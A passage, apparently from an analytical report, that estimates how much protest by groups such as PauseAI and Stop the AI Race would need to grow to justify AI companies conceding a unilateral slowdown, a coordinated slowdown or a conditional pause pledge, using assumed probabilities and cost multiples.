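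The larger benefit of a coordinated slowdown may be that it is more likely to end the protests. Da Rui and Fournes agree that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution, so PauseAI would probably keep protesting after one. Suppose protest has an 80 percent chance of lasting, and conceding has a 25 percent chance of ending it if the slowdown is unilateral and a 75 percent chance if it is coordinated. In the middle estimates, protest would then have to grow by a factor of about 680 to match the cost of a three-month unilateral slowdown, and about 66 for a coordinated one.

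A single company can promise the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race asks for, but it cannot grant a coordinated slowdown by itself. The conditional pause has a middle multiple of 10, one of the lowest in the table.

The promise becomes more expensive as other companies make it. If enough rivals signed to raise the chance of a year's joint stop from the assumed 10 percent to 50 percent, the expected cost would be $0.4 billion to $10 billion. The last company to sign would have the most reason to refuse, because it would be agreeing to an actual stop, for which the middle multiple is 92 instead of 10.
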